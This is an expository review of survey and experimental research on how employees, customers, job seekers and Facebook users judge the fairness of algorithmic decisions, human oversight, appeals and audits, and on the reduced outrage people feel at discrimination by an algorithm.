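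The 11.1-point gain from having an overseer is thus about as large as the gain from ten fewer wrong decisions in every hundred. Respondents were not told whether the overseer had corrected anything. In some versions of the text, she was a "privacy professional", with no obvious qualification to judge whether a prisoner is dangerous.

### Tyler's theory of fair procedure

The idea that a fair procedure can help people accept losing comes mainly from the psychologist Tom Tyler. In an interview on the podcast Common Law, he advised authorities to focus on "creating procedures that they will experience as being fair". In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, he divides this experience into fair decision-making and fair personal treatment. Decision-making is fair if people have a voice, meaning a chance to put their side, and the authority is neutral. Personal treatment is fair if the authority shows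 people respect and gives them reason to trust its motives. In *Governing Amid Diversity*, he applied the theory to governments, which need citizens to accept decisions that many of them dislike.

Good evidence for the theory comes from real disputes. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how New Jersey introduced informal arbitration hearings in the 1980s for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to reduce the number of trials. But the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because many parties now chose a hearing. In surveys, they rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money. In federal arbitration, whether people accepted the result depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was than on how much money they received.

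But people may call a procedure fair because they got the result they wanted. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) separated the effects of procedure and outcome by varying both in 27 experiments in Sweden. In some of them, school classes received about $290 to give to charity or spend on a party, and the researchers varied, among other things, whether pupils voted directly or others decided for them. Across the experiments, getting the result they wanted affected participants' willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. It also made them judge the procedure fairer.

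This criticism matters for firms because they can change a procedure but cannot directly change how fair it feels. Martin and Waldman's surveys partly support Tyler. An appeal, unlike an audit, an overseer or an impact assessment, gives the affected person a voice, and it is the safeguard that made an unfavorable decision more acceptable. Even with an appeal, however, respondents rated bad outcomes well below good ones, and Tyler's theory does not explain why treating one person fairly should excuse the use of race.

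Reading a single sentence in a survey is also a poor substitute for being treated well. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, a study of American courts, found that the courts' legitimacy depended most on whether people thought judges were trustworthy and cared about them, and less on voice and neutrality. A slider rating of a review board cannot capture whether its members were polite, listened and answered the applicant's arguments. Tyler's effect might therefore be stronger in a real appeal, or weaker if the appeal turned out to be an online form that nobody answered.

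### Reading about someone else's rejection

Respondents in the nine surveys judged decisions about an invented person, which may be the surveys' most serious limitation. An earlier experiment on the same marketplace suggests that people's priorities change when the decision is about them. For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Wang, Harper and Zhu told 590 workers that an algorithm had examined their records to decide whether they qualified for better-paid tasks, but in fact assigned passes and fails at random.

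Failing lowered the workers' rating of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. Learning that the algorithm made many more errors about some groups, such as women, lowered the rating by only 0.40. In Martin and Waldman's Survey 7, by contrast, a decision based on race lowered ratings by 42.4 points and a bad outcome lowered them by 15.2. People may judge a firm's treatment of strangers on principle but care much more about the result when it is their own. The comparison is not exact, because unequal error rates sound less offensive than a decision based on race.

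Wang, Harper and Zhu also found no clear overall benefit from having staff consider the algorithm's decisions case by case, or from publishing how it worked. Publishing details increased the damage when the algorithm was biased, so a firm that expects transparency to win acceptance should first check its algorithm for bias.

The way Martin and Waldman collected answers also limits their findings. Respondents took about ten minutes to rate up to 30 cases, or roughly 20 seconds each, and earned less than $2. They were not a representative sample of Americans. Martin and Waldman reply that this matters less because they were studying how the parts of a decision affect ratings. That is reasonable for a large effect such as race, but less convincing for differences of three or four points, especially since ratings from the same person are not independent.

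The answers are also old. Martin and Waldman submitted the paper in May 2021, before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. People who now use AI at work every day might trust it more, or know more about its mistakes.

### Job seekers in 2026

No direct replication of the nine surveys appears to exist. The closest recent replication, Fang, Zhou and Chen's (2025) *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated a different experiment, in which explaining an automated decision increased trust in it. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, records the result as mixed. The benefit of explanations held up, but accessibility also mattered, unlike in the original.

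*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tests several of the same safeguards in a survey of 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each person chose between two hiring systems eight times. The systems differed at random in six features. The table shows how much each feature increased the probability that a job seeker would choose a system.

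| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among those who pass | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A person re-examines a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
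| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent firm audits for bias | 6.8 |

These results agree with Martin and Waldman's finding that people value an appeal more than an audit. The results on human involvement differ, but the human's role was also different. Martin and Waldman's professional only oversaw an automated decision, whereas the job seekers were choosing a person who would make the decision, and people may reasonably distinguish between those roles. The question format may also matter, since forced choices tend to bring out preferences that a slider might miss.

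The researchers wanted to know why people value an appeal. Job seekers valued it about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The same was true of the audit and the option of a human evaluation. If the purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes, it should have mattered more when the system made more of them. The result fits Tyler's view that being heard has a value of its own. But the job seekers may also have doubted that an appeal would work at a firm with such a bad system, and the survey cannot rule that out.

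An unfavorable decision can become more acceptable even without an appeal. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people learned of policy decisions they opposed. Those who used a display of other people's experiences with the issue found the decisions more legitimate than those who did not. A firm might similarly make its decisions more acceptable to some customers by telling them about fraud victims, but that would not help a customer it had wrongly accused.

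### What persuades and what protects

The job seekers' choices show that people can accept human oversight that does little to protect them. When AI screens applicants first, the person who decides never sees the ones it has rejected, so she cannot correct wrongful rejections at that stage. Yet this arrangement was almost as popular as one in which a person sees every applicant, and the small difference did not grow as errors became more common.

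An appeal protects people, but how much depends on figures respondents did not have. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply and the system wrongly rejects 300. If a quarter of those appeal and the board corrects 40% of the errors it sees, 30 people get a second chance. If the system wrongly rejects only 100, 10 do. Reducing the errors from 300 to 100 would spare 200 people. Job seekers still valued an appeal more than half as much as that reduction, however often the system erred.

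They were not necessarily wrong. An applicant may want someone to hear her even if she will probably lose, and she can use an appeal herself but cannot change the error rate. But a firm that knows this can choose the cheaper way to please her. An appeals board that listens courteously and rejects every appeal might do well in a survey. MacCoun warns that people's regard for fair procedure leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation.

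Audits impress people least, but they can reveal discrimination that no reviewer would notice in a single file. Their benefit to the firm's reputation is mostly indirect, and applicants will probably never credit them for it. An audit that leads the firm to remove race from a model protects applicants and spares the firm a penalty of 40 points or more if its use of race were to come out.

Martin and Waldman recommend that lawmakers consider limits on what data firms may use, instead of relying on procedures. The surveys are good evidence that procedures will not make people accept a system that uses race. But the cases did not vary whether a safeguard worked, so the surveys do not show that appeals or audits fail to protect people. Auditors would also need to check that firms obey any limits on data.

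An appeal needs careful design if it is to do more than reassure people. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research in which people thought an appeal was fairer if a new person heard it. Using a new reviewer is also a sensible protection, since the original one has a reason to defend her decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions to a public consultation, notes that existing complaints procedures were designed for human errors. A board used to asking whether an official was careless may not think to ask whether a model underestimates every applicant with a career gap.

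*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that an appeal adds to legitimacy only if the second look is "more than theatrical". It proposes fixed deadlines, an appeal unit separate from the people who made the decision, and an outside body the person can turn to next. Firms would also keep a public register of appeals, their results and any changes to the rules. The register is the most useful of these proposals because it would show whether appeals improve the system or only settle individual complaints. A firm could also test its appeals process by having an outsider re-examine 100 randomly chosen rejected appeals without being told how they were decided.

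## How employees, customers and investors respond, and whom they blame

Employees and customers tend to rate a decision as fairer when a person rather than an algorithm makes it, but people are angrier about discrimination by a person. A firm may therefore win acceptance for its decisions by saying that staff make them, and reduce anger after a scandal by blaming the software.

### Employees who feel reduced to numbers

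*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports five experiments in which people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when managers did, even though an algorithm has no favourites. In the first, 199 people recruited online read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. They rated the fairness of the process at 4.92 out of 7 when managers chose the workers and at 4.21 when an algorithm did.

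Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 against 6. But they believed it gave less attention to leadership, attitude and potential, and this belief helped to explain the lower fairness rating. Newman and colleagues use the term reductionism for employees' complaint that the process turns them into numbers without accounting for how the facts about them fit together. For example, a saleswoman who sold less in spring because she was training two new colleagues would have good reason to fear that the process would count her lower sales but not the reason for them.

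In the largest experiment, 1,654 employees at a private university read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. Either a human resources (HR) team or an algorithm would run it, and it would consider either countable things, such as hours worked, or qualities such as leadership. Employees rated the team 3.52 for fairness and the algorithm 3.35. This difference is so small that an employee who had read about the team would give a higher rating than one who had read about the algorithm only about 53% of the time. Employees also said they would feel slightly less committed to the university if an algorithm decided.

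The criteria mattered more than who applied them, since replacing quantitative criteria with qualitative ones raised the fairness score from 3.30 to 3.58. An employer with narrow criteria might therefore gain more by broadening them than by having a person apply them. However, the university never introduced the process, and only about 16% of invited staff took part, so employers cannot use the experiment to estimate how many people would resign.

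In another of the experiments, 189 people judged how a company set its year-end bonuses. They rated processes run mainly by an algorithm as less fair than those run mainly by people, and letting HR staff adjust the algorithm's figure by up to 10% did little to improve the ratings. Their distrust seems reasonable, because a reviewer who can raise a €1,000 bonus to no more than €1,100 cannot correct a serious mistake.

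Disclosing the evaluation criteria did not make the algorithm seem fairer either. In the last experiment, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to real job opportunities. Some of them learned what the evaluator would look for, such as past accomplishments and tone of voice. These details made the evaluator seem fairer only when the evaluator was human. Students who received no details rated the human and the algorithm about the same.

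These findings date from before language models became familiar. Software can now read an employee's account of her year and ask her questions about it, so the assumption that it can only count is out of date, though employees may still hold it. When Newman and colleagues told 197 students about an algorithm that assessed videos of staff explaining their work, the students still rated it below a manager, at 3.87 against 4.35. But few of the students had probably encountered such a system, and someone who uses AI every day might judge it differently.

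### Customers and the person who is said to decide

Two experiments led by Mireia Yurrita at Delft University of Technology reached different results on human involvement. The first, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023), asked 267 people about automated loan decisions. An explanation made people feel better informed, and a chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. A human overseer had no clear effect, much as Martin and Waldman found in their surveys. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes this as a sign that an overseer's presence alone may not be enough.

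The second experiment gave the person a larger role. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) based it on a system that the city of Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who let out property, then showed each of 223 others one of eight versions of the system. In half of the versions, the AI assessed a reported address, and the system automatically sent the owner a warning letter if the rental looked illegal. In the other half, the AI only flagged the address, and a civil servant used her own judgement to decide whether to send the letter.

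Participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. They also rated the civil servant higher on ability, integrity and benevolence, though the benevolence score was still below the midpoint. Participants who gave the decision-maker higher scores for ability and integrity tended to rate the process as fairer, while benevolence made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for the other two. People apparently wanted competence and integrity from a city looking for illegal rentals, but didn't expect kindness.

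Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the person's role differed. In the loan experiment, the person stepped in only when the AI was unsure, whereas in Amsterdam the person made every decision to send a warning. This explanation is unproven, since the two experiments also involved different decisions, but it is plausible. It also fits the 2026 survey of American job seekers, who strongly preferred a system in which AI makes suggestions and a person decides.

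*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), a study of public decisions, varied the person's role in smaller steps. It described four ways of planning police work, admitting pupils to schools and matching refugees with towns. These ranged from a person doing everything to a machine making a final decision that nobody could override. The two mixed arrangements in between are shown here with the other experiments.

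| What the person does | Tested by | Fairness compared with a machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the result by up to 10% | Newman and colleagues | Much the same |
| Steps in when the AI is unsure | Yurrita Semperena and colleagues | No clear difference |
| Usually relies on the AI, but sometimes analyses the case herself | Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Higher |
| Assesses what the AI has flagged and decides | Yurrita and colleagues | Higher |
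| Always analyses the case herself before deciding | Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Highest of the four arrangements |

On the whole, people give most credit to a reviewer who forms her own view, which is encouraging because such a reviewer is also more likely to find mistakes. More worryingly, the third row shows that even a person who usually accepts the machine's answer was enough to raise the rating. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also report that people cared little whether a human did all the work or the machine did most of it.

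Participants had to take every description on trust, as customers do. Uber said a specialised team examined each fraud case, but three drivers had to go to an appeal court to establish that the company could not prove this. A bank that writes "our staff make the final decision" benefits from that claim immediately, however little time its staff have to decide. It could back the claim by publishing how often they reject the AI's recommendation.

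Fairness ratings also leave out much of what people want after a bad decision. Yurrita and her co-authors interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviewees wanted help making sense of the decision and contesting it, and they wanted responsibility to rest with the right party.

### Facebook users and decisions they dislike

Social media companies make millions of decisions about which posts to remove, and many users reject those decisions whoever makes them. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 93 American Facebook users to judge four such decisions each, about real posts on subjects such as racism and vaccination. The researchers chose at random whether each post stayed up and who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users.

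Participants rated their satisfaction with the decision, their trust in the process, its fairness, and whether Facebook should keep using it and give it authority. Together, these ratings formed a legitimacy score from 5 to 25. Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than juries. They also scored about one point higher than contractors, but that difference could be due to chance.

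The researchers had expected juries to do best because they are independent and democratic. Participants were more worried that jurors would push their own opinions, and some did not think Facebook users were fit for the task. About half of the participants named algorithms as the most impartial of the four, but more named them as the least trustworthy than as the most trustworthy, apparently because many doubted that software could understand context.

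Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered far more than who had made it. Each step on the researchers' five-point scale of agreement made a difference of 1.87 points, about the same as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel, and the gap between strong disagreement and strong agreement was about 7.4 points. Someone who thinks Facebook should have left a post up will therefore probably still object if experts removed it, though a little less than if an algorithm had.

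The researchers deliberately chose posts on which people disagreed, so whether participants agreed with a decision could matter more. Nearly everyone would want the same result for an obvious scam, and differences between processes might then stand out more. The participants were also bystanders, and they knew the experts they preferred only by that label, because the short description gave little detail about how Facebook would choose them.

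Pan and colleagues recommend that experts write the rules and hear the most disputed appeals, since no panel could read every post. A bank could similarly have experts approve the criteria for closing accounts and decide the hardest appeals. This probably wouldn't satisfy many of the customers whose accounts stay closed.

### Investors

None of these experiments involved investors, so they support only a guess about how shareholders respond. Like the Facebook users, most shareholders watch from outside while a company makes decisions about other people. They might therefore judge its AI mainly by results, and lose interest in how it works as long as profits rise. But the AI's mistakes can also lose them money, so an investor who doesn't object to a biased hiring system may still worry about a lawsuit over it.

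Market prices are a poor guide to how investors respond, because a company that announces an AI board member or an automated audit often publishes other news at the same time. To separate the effects, researchers could give professional investors identical accounts, telling half of them that the auditor's AI had read every contract and the other half that staff had read a sample. They would ask what each investor would pay for the shares, reveal a fraud that the auditor had missed, and ask again. The first answers would measure confidence in AI, and the change after the fraud was revealed would measure how severely investors punish its failure.

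### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments on reactions to failure. In most of them, participants read about AeonTech, an invented company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either an HR specialist or an algorithm gave women lower ratings than men. The table gives average answers from three of the experiments, on a scale from 0 to 100.

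| What participants rated | A person discriminated | An algorithm discriminated |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination (770 people) | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| Prejudice behind it (the same people) | 74.7 | 59.4 |
| Outrage at the company before they knew of any discrimination (458 people) | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards (the same people) | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination (225 men) | 66.6 | 49.1 |

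Participants were less outraged by the algorithm because they saw less prejudice in it. A first sample of 240 people gave an unclear result for outrage at the discrimination, so the researchers added more participants. The effect also appeared in several other samples, including a large British one, where it was smaller.

For a firm's reputation, the fourth row matters more than the first. People disliked the company from the start for letting an algorithm screen applicants. News of the discrimination then raised their outrage less than when a person was responsible, but both companies ended up at about the same level. Asking about the company before the news may have influenced the later answers. In a further experiment, people who compared two discriminating companies side by side judged the one with the algorithm about five points less harshly.

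The difference of more than 17 points in liability comes from a question about intentional discrimination only. American law also lets applicants sue over a hiring practice that puts women at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended it, and using an algorithm is no defence against that claim. The researchers asked only men, because they wanted the views of people whom the discrimination did not affect. In the British sample, the algorithm reduced men's outrage more clearly than women's.

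In one study, 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies judged hiring bias less harshly when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, and the difference was largest among those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI. They may understand that a model can learn a bias from old data without anyone intending it. But a rejected applicant loses the job either way, and the firm could have tested the model before using it.

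### What firms gain by naming the software

These results give a firm a reason to describe the same process differently depending on how it turns out. In the side-by-side experiment, a separate group compared two companies that hired a larger share of women than most of their competitors. They gave 41.9 points of credit to the company that had used an algorithm and 50.8 to the one that had used a person. A firm that attributed its results to software would therefore avoid about five points of blame after a bad result but lose about nine points of credit after a good one. It does best if it credits its recruiters for good results and blames the algorithm for bad ones. When people and software both took part, outsiders can hardly dispute the firm's account.

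Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when a machine acts for them. If the public is also less angry about what the machine does, managers have an incentive to give it vague, profit-seeking goals, because they risk less guilt and less bad press.

The protection depends on the software supplier's reputation. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly. Outrage at the discrimination reached 5.83 out of 7, practically the same as for a human recruiter (5.85). When they described the supplier as having a good record with women, outrage was lower, at 4.96, although the algorithm had done the same thing. A buyer could therefore get some protection from a supplier's good reputation without checking whether the product works.

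### Whether a reviewer takes the blame

Bigman and colleagues compared a person with an algorithm, so their results do not show how people respond when an algorithm recommends a rejection and a person approves it. If people are angrier at a human because they suspect prejudice, as the study proposes, adding a reviewer may increase their anger by giving them someone to suspect. Elish's argument about the human who absorbs the blame for a machine supports the same prediction. But the reviewer might also make the firm look careful, or make people wonder why it gave her such poor software.

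A good test would distinguish between moving blame from the firm to the reviewer and adding blame. If participants divide 100 points of blame between the two, the firm's share has to fall whenever the reviewer receives any, so researchers should ask about each separately. Suppose people rate a firm's blame for a fully automated rejection at 65. If they rate the firm at 45 and the reviewer at 50 when a person has approved the rejection, some of the blame has moved. If they rate the firm at 65 and the reviewer at 50, the firm's blame is unchanged and the total has increased.

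The test should also tell some participants about the conditions the reviewer worked under. A reviewer who had an hour for the case and ignored a clear mistake deserves more blame than one who had to approve 15 cases an hour. A firm accused of discrimination will usually be more willing to name the employee who approved the decision than to publish her workload, so the public may judge her without knowing the most important fact.

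If blame does shift from the firm to the human reviewer, the firm benefits from a weak reviewer in two ways. Her presence makes the process look fairer when things go well, and the firm can blame her when they don't. Giving her more time would cost money and make her harder to blame. Regulators can remove much of this advantage by holding the firm liable for the decision regardless of what the reviewer did, and by asking how many cases she had to review before asking who she is.

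### Why the findings conflict

The experiments do not show a general dislike of algorithms. In their review of earlier research, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe studies in which people preferred the algorithm. Preferences depend partly on the task. Nagtegaal found that public employees considered a human fairer for complex work that is hard to quantify, but an algorithm fairer for simple work. Staff could reasonably want software to calculate a travel allowance but a person to choose a new head of department, although both are personnel decisions.

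Studies differ on how people view algorithms in high-stakes decisions. Araujo and colleagues found that people thought algorithms were fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, such as criminal charges. Wang found that Americans disliked the use of algorithms in bail decisions. People facing a serious decision may prefer a machine's consistency or a person's understanding, depending on which kind of mistake they fear more.

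How people respond to an algorithm also depends on the human it would replace. Most experiments compare the algorithm with an unnamed manager or official, whom participants can imagine as competent and fair. Miller and Keiser showed black participants a picture suggesting that few black people worked for the local police, and these participants preferred a traffic camera to an officer. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues likewise found that concern about inequality makes algorithms more attractive in medicine. A bank whose branch managers have a reputation for turning away immigrants might therefore gain trust by automating, at least among immigrants.

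These results could change as people become more familiar with AI. When Newman and colleagues asked participants how typical each process was, managers scored 67 out of 100 and the algorithm 38, and people tended to rate a more typical process as fairer. The belief that algorithms overlook personal qualities still mattered after the researchers accounted for typicality. But some of the resistance they measured before 2020 may have been a reaction to AI's novelty, and that part should have weakened as employers and banks made AI routine. Researchers would need to repeat the same experiments to find out how much.

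Finally, nearly all of these participants judged a decision that affected somebody else or nobody. The students who prepared for a video interview came closest to a real case, but they never received a result. They saw no clear difference between a person and an algorithm until they heard more about the criteria. The workers in Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment did receive a result, and they cared more about it than about bias against others. A bank that wants to know how customers will react should therefore ask those it has refused, some weeks after they receive the refusal letter.
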